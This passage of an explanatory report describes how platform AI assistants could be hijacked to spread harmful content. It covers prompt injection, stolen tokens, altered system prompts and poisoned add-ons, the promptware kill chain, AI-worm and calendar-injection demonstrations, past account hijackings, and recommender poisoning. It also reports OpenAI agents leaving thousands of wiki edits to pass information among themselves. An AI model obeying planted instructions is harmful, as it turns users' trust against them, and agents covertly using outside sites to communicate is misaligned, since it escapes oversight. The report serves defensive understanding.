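# How trusted AI assistants could be hijacked to spread harmful content

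## What makes an assistant useful to someone who wants to spread harm

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. People use assistants to look things up, draft letters and, increasingly, do tasks such as sending an email or paying for a purchase. A platform assistant is one that a large service offers its users and that can answer them, act for them or post in public. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta AI are among the largest.

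Anyone who wants to spread a scam or a political message needs people to send it to, and needs those people to believe it. Spammers and propagandists have had to buy or steal both, using purchased address lists, fake followers and hacked accounts. A platform assistant already has its users' trust and reach, which is the number of people an assistant or account can put a message in front of. Hijacking an assistant means making it serve someone other than its user and its operator, the company that runs it. The hijacker then uses it to deliver a payload, which may be a phishing link (a link to a fake page that collects passwords), malware, a scam or a persuasive message.

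The big assistants each have around a billion users. OpenAI said at a press briefing around the start of December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. OpenAI's head of consumer products had given the same total a month earlier, and IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) put the growth at 200 million users in two months. Alphabet's 28 October figure for the Gemini app is more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

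Meta's user count is less certain. In a spring 2025 video quoted by eNCA, Mark Zuckerberg said that a billion people were using Meta AI across the company's apps. In July 2026, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that the assistant's daily users had risen 60% since a rebuild, so the old total is probably too low. The three companies count users over different periods, so their figures can't be used to rank the assistants.

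Meta also promotes the idea of an assistant that acts on a user's behalf. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, within about two months of its launch in August 2026. That is far fewer than a billion, but permission to act lets a hijacked assistant reach people other than its own user.

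### Two directions

An assistant can deliver harmful content to its own user in an answer, for example by giving a fraudster's number to someone who asks for their bank's helpline. It can also deliver harmful content to other people, in the user's name or the platform's. An assistant with access to a mailbox can send the fraudster's number to everyone in the address book, and Grok, the assistant on the social network X, posts publicly under its own name.

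Harmful content in an assistant's answers relies on a different kind of trust than harmful content in the messages it sends. A person reading an answer trusts the assistant and has just asked it for help, while a person who gets a message from a colleague's account trusts the colleague and may not know that an assistant wrote it. Outgoing messages can also reach people who have never used an assistant, whereas answers can reach only those who use the assistant while it is hijacked.

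Business assistants are a slightly less clear case, because the user is a customer who came to talk to a company. More than a million businesses use Meta's agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. One of them, the Brazilian car rental company Movida, has a WhatsApp agent that lets customers choose a car and pay for it in a single conversation. Returning customers can do this in as few as three messages. A hijacker who controlled such an agent could ask for money when the customer already expects to pay.

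### Four ways in

The easiest way to hijack an assistant is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the assistant reads and the assistant follows it as if it were an instruction. The attacker needs no password or access to anyone's systems. An attacker can write a web page with a passage that people cannot see but the assistant can, directing any assistant that opens the page to hand over its user's emails. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) gives an example of this kind.

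Attackers can also get in by stealing an account or access token. In an account takeover, someone gains control of another person's account and acts under that person's name. A thief who guesses a shopkeeper's password, for example, also gets the shopkeeper's assistant, with its contacts and permission to write to them. An access token is a digital key that lets one service act in a user's account at another without the password, so a thief who copies the token can do whatever the service could do. The danger is greater with a multi-tenant service, a single system that a vendor runs for many customers (tenants), because the vendor may hold keys for all of them. Thieves exploited this weakness at Salesloft Drift in 2025.

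An attacker can also change the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. If an intruder, or an employee with permission to edit the prompt, adds a line telling a bank's assistant to give out a false helpline number, every customer who writes in after that may get the wrong number. The attacker doesn't have to target customers one by one. Someone made an unauthorised change of this type to Grok's system prompt in 2025.

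The last way in is a poisoned update or add-on. For example, a user might install an extension that gives the assistant the weather forecast. Months later, its developer sells it, and the new owner releases a version that also adds ads for a fake investment scheme to the assistant's answers. The user agreed to the extension once and never checked it again. Large companies' own releases can be compromised too, as happened with Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, in 2025.

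Some of these routes bypass more safeguards than others. Prompt injection has to get past the model, and so past any judgement-based safeguard, which relies on a model to decide whether something looks harmful. A thief with a stolen token may be able to send messages without involving the model. A coded limit, which ordinary program code enforces and the model cannot waive, can still stop the thief.

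Assistants can also flood a site without being hijacked. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents were passing information to one another, the German news agency dpa reported in *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch* (Ostfriesen-Zeitung). No outsider had taken over the agents, although headlines called the wiki "hijacked". This report is about what happens when an outsider does take over an assistant.

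### How prompt injection works

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One email is from an attacker and contains, among ordinary sentences, a passage addressed to the assistant.

The assistant's software combines the system prompt, the person's request, and the emails into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, choosing each based on all the tokens before it. Those tokens include the attacker's passage, and if the passage reads like an instruction, it can make the model more likely to carry it out.

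The damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write, the damage is limited to the summary, which might include a link the attacker chose. If it has tools, the model can request an action, such as sending an email, and the surrounding software carries it out. In either case, the person has made an ordinary request and may not see anything unusual.

Well-written older software avoids a similar problem by sending a database its command and the customer's data through separate channels, so a command typed into the "surname" box is stored as a surname and not run. Language models have no such separate channel. This is the central argument of *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors on Schneier on Security, which says that a model processes a system command, a user's email and a retrieved document as a single sequence of tokens,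 with no boundary in its design between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

Their further claim that an instruction buried in a document therefore has the same authority as a system command is a little too strong. Developers mark where each part of the sequence begins and train models to give the operator's text more weight than a stranger's. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns the weighting from examples, so these measures make a hidden instruction less likely to work but not impossible. An attacker can keep rewording the passage until one version works. The model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because people reasonably ask assistants to follow a recipe or do what the boss's email asks.

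OpenAI accepts most of this. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared the problem to scams on the web. Nolan reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, to train an AI attacker that searches for injections in simulation, so that the company could fix weaknesses sooner. The attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem. He wants much clearer boundaries on what an assistant may do and whose instructions it should follow.

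Scale favours Eriksen, because even an attack that rarely works can hijack many assistants. Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in an experiment that achieve the attack's stated goal. A rate of 1% would look like a respectable defence in a test, but at that rate an attacker whose text reaches a million assistants would hijack 10,000 of them.

Schneier and his co-authors divide an attack into seven stages. The first is initial access, through prompt injection, which gets the model to follow a planted instruction. The next three are privilege escalation (bypassing the model's safety training), reconnaissance (finding out which accounts and tools the assistant can use) and persistence (keeping the planted text in the assistant's memory or in a mailbox it will read again). The last three are command and control (having the assistant fetch new instructions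 from the internet), lateral movement (spreading to other people or devices) and the final action, such as theft or fraud. The researchers think current models cannot be made immune to prompt injection, so they would focus on stopping attacks at later stages. Lateral movement is the most relevant stage for mass messaging, and there the number of messages matters as much as the injection that started them.

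### Counting messages and victims

A simple piece of accounting makes it possible to compare very different cases:

messages delivered = identities controlled × messages each can send per hour × hours until stopped

people harmed = messages delivered × share who act on the message

An identity here is any account or assistant that can send messages under a name people recognise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hijacker controls 10,000 accounts, each account can send 50 messages an hour, and the platform takes 2 hours to stop them. The hijacker can then send 10,000 × 50 × 2 = 1,000,000 messages. If 1% of them succeed, the hijacker has 10,000 victims.

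Because the terms multiply, a tenfold cut in any one of them cuts the harm tenfold. A rate limit, which caps a sender's messages or actions in a given time, reduces the second term. At 5 messages an hour, the same hijacker gets 1,000 victims. Stopping the attack after 12 minutes instead of 2 hours has the same effect. Outbound review, in which software or a person checks a message before it is sent, removes messages from the total. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean how much one compromise can affect before it is stopped, and designs that shrink it mostly do so by reducing the number of identities. Trust is part of the last term, which a platform has the least control over once a message has arrived.

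The calculation is different for payloads inside answers, because the assistant is a single identity that holds a huge number of conversations. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each came once, spread evenly over the week, about 7 million would arrive every hour. A false link in every answer for 2 hours would then reach about 14 million people, and the same invented 1% would yield about 140,000 victims. The hourly figure is low because real users come more often than once a week, but the extreme assumption that every answer carries a payload pushes the estimate up.

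The formula overstates the damage when the accounts share contacts, because it counts a person who receives ten messages as ten chances to do harm. It also treats the number of identities as fixed, so it doesn't work for a worm, a payload that makes each victim pass it on to others.

### Three grades of evidence

Some of what people know about hijacked assistants comes from real attacks. These are the best evidence that somebody wanted to hijack an assistant and could. They are a poor basis for estimating rates, because nobody counts the failed attempts and the figures often come from the breached company. Attacks can also go unnoticed for a long time. The edits to the German wiki stopped in June, and researchers noticed them only in late August.

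Demonstrations on live products, which researchers normally carry out on their own accounts, rank one grade lower as evidence. "Invitation Is All You Need", which Schneier on Security summarises, describes an attack in which researchers put an instruction in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant opened the video-call program Zoom and streamed the user's camera without the user's knowledge. Such a result proves that the product's safeguards failed at the time, but it doesn't show whether any criminal has tried the same attack, and the company may have fixed the flaw since.

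Laboratory experiments allow the most careful measurement but least resemble ordinary use. "Here Comes the AI Worm" describes an attack in which an instruction planted in one email led an assistant to copy it, together with private data, into messages it later drafted, spreading the instruction to the recipients' assistants. Researchers can repeat an attack hundreds of times and report a success rate, which they can't do with a real incident. But they also choose the model, the mailbox and the safeguards, so the rate they measure can be far off for a product with different filters or a newer model.

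## Hijacked accounts before AI assistants: Google Docs in 2017 and Twitter in 2020

Fraudsters were exploiting people's trust in familiar senders long before there were AI assistants to hijack. In May 2017 a fake Google Docs app gained access to as many as a million ordinary email accounts, each of which could reach only its owner's contacts. In July 2020 a small group of young hackers posted a bitcoin scam from 45 Twitter accounts, many of which had more than a million followers. Both attacks relied on permission to send messages and a name that people recognise, which AI assistants now have too.

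### The Google Docs worm

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began to receive what looked like an invitation from one of their contacts to open a document in Google Docs. Risher (2017) explained in *Protecting You Against Phishing*, on Google's security blog, that the link led to the attacker's app, which asked for access to the person's Google account as if it needed this to open the document. If the person agreed, the app sent the same invitation to people in their contact list.

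According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Responds To Mass Phishing Attack*, the app in the 2017 attack asked to "read, send, delete, and manage your email" and to "manage your contacts". It called itself "Google Docs", so the request seemed to come from Google. Users had also learned to agree to such requests without thinking, because so many services asked for access to their accounts.

The app got its access through OAuth, a common system for issuing access tokens. An app requests specific permissions and the user clicks to allow them, so the usual advice never to type a password into a strange website did not help.

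Google said in a statement, which Fordham University (2017) reproduced, that it had stopped the campaign in about an hour and that fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users were affected. Threatpost reported this as "up to 1 million" people, an upper limit based on the billion active Gmail users Google had reported the year before. Google didn't define "affected", but Risher wrote that the company had re-secured the affected accounts, which suggests that it counted only people who had given the app access, not everyone who received an invitation.

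To stop the worm, Google cancelled all the access users had granted the attacker, removed the fake pages and apps, and updated Gmail's filters and Safe Browsing, its system for warning people about dangerous links. Cancelling the access was probably the most important step, because the app couldn't send from anyone's account without it, and Google could withdraw it centrally without waiting for a million people to notice the problem.

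The worm did far less damage than its permissions allowed. It could read and delete email, but Google's investigators found that it had used people's contact information and exposed no other data. The email security company Cloudmark (2017) suspected the attack's success had surprised its makers. Cloudmark was flagging the invitations as spam within a minute of the first one, and it thought a version aimed at a few chosen people might have lasted much longer. Google tightened its rules for outside apps within days, according to Dark Reading's *Google Ratchets Up OAuth Policies in Wake of Phishing Attacks* (2017).

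### The Twitter takeover

The Twitter hijackers got in by calling employees, pretending to be from the IT department and offering to fix a problem with the VPN, the software that connects people working from home to their company's network. Such problems were common during the pandemic, as Insurance Journal's *Twitter Security Failure Prompts Call for Regulating Internet Giants as Systemic Risks* (2020) notes, so the calls were believable.

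Some of the employees the attackers tricked had no permission to manage users' accounts. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the attackers used these employees' logins to look around the company's internal systems and learn how its support teams worked. They then targeted colleagues who did have access to the account tools. With those tools they could reset a user's password, log in and post. They also got past Twitter's two-factor protections, which ask for a second proof of identity besides the password.

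The scam began on 15 July 2020 with posts from accounts that had short, collectable names. At around 20:00 UTC it spread to the accounts of cryptocurrency companies, and at 20:17 it reached Elon Musk's. It then spread to others, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Bill Gates and Apple. In the posts, the attackers promised to send back double any bitcoin that people sent to a given address. By Twitter's final count, the attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven.

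Twitter announced at 21:45 that it was dealing with a security incident. Soon afterwards it stopped many accounts, including large numbers of verified ones (those whose owners' identity Twitter had confirmed), from posting or changing their passwords. It also locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. Twitter's software enforced the block on hijackers and owners alike, so the US National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, was at first unable to tweet a tornado warning. Many accounts could post again later that evening.

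New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates cryptocurrency companies in the state, investigated the Twitter hack at the governor's request. According to the law firm Orrick (2020), the department found that the hackers had obtained logins from four employees. It also criticised Twitter's access controls and security monitoring. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer for seven months, and the shift to home working had made it easier to impersonate IT staff over the phone, according to The Regulatory Review's *Social Media’s Cybersecurity Shortcomings* (2021). The department wanted a new federal regulator for the largest social media companies.

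The report called the hackers' method a "simple technique", and the person whom prosecutors described as the mastermind was 17. The method was so powerful because it gave the hackers access to a support tool that worked on almost anyone's account. Bloomberg News reported that as many as 1,500 Twitter employees and partners had access to tools that could reset accounts. Even an excellent password couldn't protect a celebrity's account, because the attackers never had to guess it.

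### Why the scam earned so little

The Google Docs worm and the Twitter hack may have had similar reach, even though the worm used about 20,000 times as many accounts. Google never published the number of invitations, but if a million accounts had sent 100 each (an invented figure), the worm would have delivered 100 million messages. If the 45 Twitter accounts had a million followers each, one post from every account would have reached 45 million feeds. The most famous accounts had far more followers than that, but many people followed several of them, and many weren't looking at Twitter that afternoon.

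Different controls would have worked against each attack. A limit on how many emails the app could send could have slowed the Google Docs worm, because the app had to write to every contact. A similar limit would have done little on Twitter, where a single post goes to all of an account's followers. Google could end the worm by cancelling one app's access. Twitter didn't know which account the hijackers would use next, so it had to stop thousands of accounts that hadn't been hijacked from posting.

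The scam made surprisingly little money given how famous the accounts were. The main bitcoin address received a little over 320 payments, and estimates of the total range from about $110,000 to $118,000. Victims may have sent less than that, because scammers sometimes pay into their own addresses to make an offer look popular.

Part of the explanation is that cryptocurrency companies blocked most of the payments their customers tried to make to the scammers. According to the regulator's figures, reported by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Coinbase stopped about 5,670 transfers worth around $1.3 million, and Square stopped 358 worth $51,000. Gemini blocked two transfers totalling $18,000, and Bitstamp blocked one of $250. Customers of Coinbase, Square and Gemini had sent about $22,000 before the blocks took effect, so those three companies stopped roughly 98% of the money.

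If all the blocked payments had gone through, the hackers would have made nearly $1.5 million, more than 12 times what they got. That is probably an overestimate, because people may have retried failed payments, which the regulator would have counted twice. Coinbase's own early count was also much lower, at just over 1,000 transfers worth $280,000, but even that is more than twice what the hackers received.

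The blocks only partly explain why so few people paid. Successful and blocked payments together came to about 6,350, or one for every 7,000 of those 45 million followers. Victims needed bitcoin or an account that could buy it, and had to be ready to send it within the couple of hours the scam lasted. The offer was also a common scam on Twitter. The hackers reused the same wording, which made their posts easy to find and delete, and anyone who saw Apple and Joe Biden make the same offer within minutes had good reason to be suspicious.

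Such an attack could do far more harm than the $118,000 figure suggests. This scam relied on people sending money through a handful of companies that could block the transfers. A false report of a bank failure or a false voting date only needs people to believe it, so there is no later step for a company to block.

### How much a known sender adds

Obama's followers knew his name, but most had never received a message from him. The Google Docs invitation came from someone the recipient knew, and researchers have measured how much difference that makes.

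The classic experiment took place at Indiana University in April 2005 and is described in *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005; final version 2007). The researchers used public social network pages to identify students' friends. They then emailed 487 students aged 18 to 24, forging the address of one of each student's friends. Another 94 students got the same message from an invented person with a university address. The link in the email led to an unfamiliar website that asked for the student's university password. The researchers counted a success only if the student entered the correct password, which the university's login service checked without storing.

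Of the students who got a message that seemed to come from a friend, 349 (72%) gave away their password, while 15 (16%) in the comparison group did. The comparison group was small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 68% to 76% and 9% to 23%. Of the successful logins, 70% came in the first 12 hours.

The experiment may understate what a hijacker can do. The researchers only forged the friend's address, while someone who controls the real account can also answer a suspicious reply. The stranger in the comparison group also had a university address, which probably made them look more trustworthy. But the participants were students at one university, picked partly because they shared a lot about themselves online, and the experiment took place more than 20 years ago. The 72% shouldn't be used as a forecast for today's users.

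Later work suggests that the channel matters as well as the sender's name. *Spear Phishing Attacks* (Schneier, 2017) reproduces the abstract of a field experiment in which Zinaida Benenson and two colleagues posed as a nonexistent person and sent more than 1,200 students a link to party pictures. By email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% on Facebook. About one in six thought they might know the sender. Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than giving away a password, so these rates aren't comparable with those from Indiana, but they show that people can trust an unknown sender somewhat more because of where the message arrives.

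Real attackers do much worse than the Indiana researchers did. In lateral phishing, an attacker hijacks an employee's account and uses it to phish other people. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They found 154 hijacked accounts, which had sent phishing emails to about 101,000 people. Of the 69 organisations they had picked at random, 10 had at least one such attack in the seven months.

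Ho et al. couldn't see who typed in a password, so they counted an attack as successful when someone received a phishing email and soon afterwards sent out a closely related one. By that test, 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the hijacking of at least 23 more. Among the attackers who succeeded, the median was one new account for every 542 colleagues targeted. Including those who failed, the rate was about one for every 1,800.

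That is around a thousand times lower than 72%. Some of the gap arises because Ho and colleagues' total excludes stolen passwords that nobody used for more phishing. But the attackers also made little use of the trust people had in the accounts' owners. They used about 41% of the hijacked accounts mainly to write to people with no close connection to the owner. Of the 180 separate phishing messages in the data, only 13 had content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed the recipient by name. Most were vague notices about a shared document or a problem with an account.

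The 154 accounts produced 23 new ones, or about 0.15 each. Lateral phishing doesn't sustain itself at this rate, because an attack keeps growing only if each victim leads to more than one other. The real number was higher than 0.15, since the researchers couldn't see new victims outside the sender's organisation. The Google Docs worm had two advantages over these attackers: victims only had to click, without entering a password, and it emailed their contacts automatically.

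The study also covers careless attackers better than careful ones. The researchers' detection software caught 87% of the known attacks in its main test, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails, but it relied heavily on the number of recipients and how unusual the link was. An attacker who wrote to three well-chosen colleagues could easily have escaped both the software and the employees who reported suspicious emails.

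### How hijackings spread between friends

In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) tracked hijackings across the whole of Twitter. They collected 8.7 billion tweets containing links, posted by 168 million people between January and October 2013, and grouped nearly identical ones. To separate stolen accounts from fake ones, they checked whether the spam was later deleted or the account suspended. Owners who regain control tend to delete the spam, whereas Twitter tends to suspend accounts that spammers created.

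The researchers found 13.9 million hijacked accounts that had sent 81 million spam tweets, or about six each. The typical hijacked account had 100 followers, while half of the fake accounts had fewer than 10. Stealing an account therefore gave a spammer a small but real audience that would have taken a long time to build. Most of the spam advertised weight-loss pills, fake followers or paid surveys. Spammers sent about 70% of it through apps that held an access token, the same kind of permission that the Google Docs worm used four years later.

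Being connected to hijacked accounts made a person more likely to lose their own. The risk was 0.1% for someone connected to one hijacked account and 1% for someone connected to 20. Google's researchers found a similar pattern in email. According to their slides for *Handcrafted fraud and extortion*, the contacts of hijacked accounts faced 36 times the usual risk, measured against a random sample of users (Slate, 2014).

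Neither result proves that the friend's messages caused the hijacking. Friends often use the same websites, so one leaked list of passwords could expose them all. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if leaks and password guessing were the main cause, the risk wouldn't climb with each additional hijacked friend. It might still climb a little if friends share many websites, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect of messages between friends.

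These outbreaks were slow. Only 30% of the victims posted spam on the first day, and the median outbreak lasted nine days. Thomas and colleagues calculated that if Twitter had detected and stopped every outbreak within 24 hours, it would have spared the other 70%. A 24-hour response would have been too late for the Google Docs worm. The more an attack depends on people to carry it out, the more time a platform has to respond, so an attack that sends its own messages leaves very little.

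### Since then

Attackers still use stolen accounts in this way. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) traces 24 phishing emails involving 14 institutions. The attacker used one stolen password to log in to a university's network and another to send email through a second university's mail server to people at a third. The researchers think this may be an attempt to imitate normal correspondence and exploit the trust between universities.

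The biggest change is that convincing messages now take less effort to write. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on about 9,000 employees of a large American university, run through the system its security team already used for phishing exercises. Some employees received emails written by communications professionals, and others received emails written by a language model. The model's emails worked as well overall, and significantly better in a scenario built around current events at the university. One of the most effective scenarios was a message from a supervisor's hijacked account, for which the model roughly matched the professionals.

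The researchers also questioned 34 of the employees who had entered their details. Their main reasons for doing so included the sender's identity and the email's relevance and urgency. A hijacker with access to a mailbox can supply all three, because the mailbox shows who the owner's boss is and what they discussed that morning. In 2018, hardly any of the attackers that Ho and colleagues studied looked for this information. An assistant that already reads the mailbox could write a different message to every contact, with no extra work for the hijacker.

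## Fake trending topics in Turkey and planted recommendations in AI assistants

A recommendation system picks which items to show a person, and in what order. The items may be videos, products or posts, or companies when someone asks an assistant for a good accountant. Software scores each item using signals of what people like, such as clicks, purchases and replies. Anyone who can fake enough of those signals can move an item up the list without breaking into the platform. The Twitter hackers of 2020 needed accounts with millions of followers, but a high ranking can show an item to more people than its promoters' own accounts reach.

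### From signals to a ranking

Many rankings are weighted sums. After Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the data scientist Jeff Allen found that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like half as much as one retweet, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter, now X, has since replaced that formula. Its main feed uses a model based on Grok to predict how likely a user is to engage with each post, then adds up the weighted predictions, according to the description xAI publishes with the code. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the model learns from users' likes, replies and shares, which fake users can also produce.

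Shops and video sites often recommend items that people view together. A site can score a pair of videos like this:

score = people who viewed both ÷ (views of the first × views of the second)

The division stops hugely popular videos from appearing next to every other video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that video A has 1,000 views, video B has 500, and 50 people watched both. B's score next to A is 50 ÷ (1,000 × 500), or 100 in a million. An attacker's video has 100 views, and only 2 of those people also watched A, so it scores 20 in a million. The attacker then views A and the attacker's video together ten times. This also raises the view counts of both videos, so the attacker's video now scores 12 ÷ (1,010 × 110), or about 108 in a million. B's score falls to 99, which puts the attacker's video ahead.

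Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried this on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn and showed that it could work on live services. Sites usually require a minimum popularity before they recommend an item, so an attacker promoting a new video also needs enough fake views to reach that minimum. The researchers suggested that sites count only registered users' visits and round the view counts they display, to make it harder for attackers to work out how many visits to fake.

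### Turkey's trending list

Twitter's national trending lists were simpler, because they showed everyone in a country the same popular words and slogans. Researchers at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, discovered that attackers had been faking Turkey's list since 2015. Their paper, *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021), explains how the attackers did it. "Astroturfing" means passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one, and these campaigns were "ephemeral" because the attackers removed the evidence.

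The attackers controlled many accounts, some fake and some hijacked. To make a slogan trend, they had hundreds of these accounts post it within a few minutes, along with random words from a Turkish dictionary that helped the posts get past spam filters. One post translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted their posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter refreshed its trends every five minutes but didn't check whether the posts behind them still existed. In 71% of the cases the researchers could time, the attackers had deleted every post before the slogan appeared on the list.

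Deleting the posts kept the owners of hijacked accounts from noticing them and left other users with no spam to report. It also let whoever ordered the trend post under it first. Rate limits on accounts would have done little to stop the attacks, since each account posted only once per attack.

To see the attack from inside, the researchers opened an account and signed it up for a free-followers scheme that stole passwords and advertised itself through fake trends. Over the next six months, the account posted and deleted 563 tweets without their involvement. These tweets showed the researchers what to look for in a public archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They compared the archive with a list of every Turkish trend since 2013. They classed a trend as fake if the sample held at least four deleted nonsense posts about it, or roughly 400 across Twitter, and if the attackers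 had deleted more than 45% of the nonsense posts. On 851 trends the researchers had labelled by hand, this rule missed about 1% of the fakes and flagged no real trends.

They found 108,682 accounts that pushed 19,485 different slogans between June 2015 and September 2019. From June to September 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of Turkey's daily top five and 26.7% of its top ten. Their share of the top five peaked at 68.4% on 19 June 2019, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. The same attacks accounted for about a fifth of the worldwide top ten.

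Almost half of the top five trending topics in Turkey were fake, though EPFL's *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021) announced that share for trending topics as a whole. Across the top 50 since 2015, 6.6% were fake. That figure understates how much of what people saw was fake, because the attackers aimed for the most visible positions and a 1% sample misses small attacks.

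In February 2023, just 200 accounts posted a slogan accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, all within the same minute. That was enough to make it the top trend in Turkey and the eighth worldwide, according to *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023). Turkey had nearly 12 million active Twitter users in the earlier study.

Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 accounts and found that 486 had recent, original posts and conversations. They suspect that attackers had hijacked most or all of these 486. The 13 owners they interviewed either hadn't known about the hijacking or felt unable to stop it, and didn't consider it serious enough to deal with.

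The attackers seem to have sold trends to anyone who would pay. About a third of the slogans from 2019 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites, and 12% were about party politics. Accounts that promoted the governing party also promoted its main rival. ÇiftlikBank, a fraudulent investment scheme posing as a farming company, used fake trends 29 times before its head fled with $129 million. Nobody knows how much of that money the trends brought in. Some slogans spread beyond Twitter. A network of controlled accounts started "Syrians get out", which trended in September 2018, and journalists and academics mistook it for an outburst of public feeling.

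The researchers told Twitter about the flaw in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged it both times. EPFL reports that the company declined to change anything after the first warning and didn't answer follow-up emails after the second.

Twitter did remove accounts, often thousands at a time. In autumn 2021 more than 10,000 of the attackers' accounts stopped working. The average share of fake trends fell from 30% during 2021 to 10% in March 2022, but by November 2022 it had risen to 20%. The attackers had plenty of replacements. Among the accounts still on the platform, 65% had joined their first attack more than a year after they were created, so the attackers were probably keeping old accounts in reserve or buying them. The attacks were still going on in April 2023, a month before Turkey's general election.

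Elmas and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy, ranking a trend lower for every deleted post. Attackers could have responded by leaving their posts up, but then the owners of the hijacked accounts would have seen the posts and other users could have reported them.

### How few fake users it takes

Personalised recommendations are harder to manipulate on a large scale, because each user gets a different list. Huang, Mu and colleagues attacked a personalised recommender system in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021). The system learns from a large table of users and items, which is mostly empty because nobody has rated or listened to everything. A neural network predicts the missing entries, and each user gets the ten items with the highest predictions.

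The researchers added fake users, each of whom rated the item they wanted to promote and up to 30 others. They chose the others with the help of their own copy of the system, so as to link the promoted item to as many real users' tastes as possible. Researchers call this poisoning, because the false data gets into the material the system learns from. Here are their results for unpopular items when the number of fake users was 5% of the number of real ones, with the percentages also converted into people:

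| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | Share of real users shown the item | Real users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (music) | 701 | about 35 | 0.03% → 1.61% | about 11 |
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 943 | about 47 | 0% → 2.06% | about 19 |
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 6,040 | about 302 | 0% → 0.60% | about 36 |

The Last.fm result is an increase of more than 50 times, but it took about 35 fake listeners to reach 11 real ones. On the largest dataset, the attack needed eight fake users for every real one it reached. The attacker in these tests also knew the ratings and the design of the system, which an outsider often would not. However, the researchers' detector, trained to spot unusual rating patterns, mistook about 30% of the fake users for real ones.

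Later attacks need a smaller share of fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that first promotes a "trigger" item that already suits people's tastes, then has fake users choose it together with the item the attacker wants to sell. The paper reports a noticeable effect with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of a platform's users. On a service with 100 million users, that would be 50,000 accounts, fewer than half as many as the Turkish study found. But the experiments used research datasets of books, games and films, so nobody has shown that the percentage holds on a service of that size.

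### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders borrow the design of language models. They give every product a short code and generate the code of the next recommendation one token at a time, much as an assistant writes a sentence. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fake shopping histories could steer such a system. The team, which included researchers from Meta, built its recommenders on small versions of the Qwen and Llama language models.

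Adding random shopping histories that ended with the promoted product raised its chance of appearing in the top ten by just 0.1 percentage points when the fakes made up 1% of the training data for an Amazon dataset of industrial supplies. Placing a popular trigger product just before it in every fake history raised the gain to 43.3 points. When the researchers then chose the products before the trigger more carefully, fakes making up only 0.5% of the data gave a gain of 36.7 points. In one example, the attack moved a metal clamp from outside the system's top 50 suggestions to first place for a shopper who had just looked at a digital caliper, a measuring tool.

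These gains aren't comparable to Huang and colleagues' results because Zhang et al. counted only shoppers whose latest item was the trigger. Recommendations for most other shoppers stayed about as good as before, which makes the attack hard to notice. A standard fraud detector caught at most 1.2% of the fake users, barely more than the 1% of real users it flagged by mistake. Zhang et al. used public data and assumed that an attacker could send many test queries to the recommender.

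Fake user activity may still matter more than altered text, even when a language model makes the recommendations. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), small changes to a product's description did little by themselves, and adding fake user activity made them more effective on all three datasets. But a recommender that can follow instructions is also vulnerable to prompt injection. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an earlier attack, DrunkAgent, that promotes a product by hiding instructions in its description, which doesn't require a crowd of fake shoppers.

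### Planted preferences in an assistant's memory

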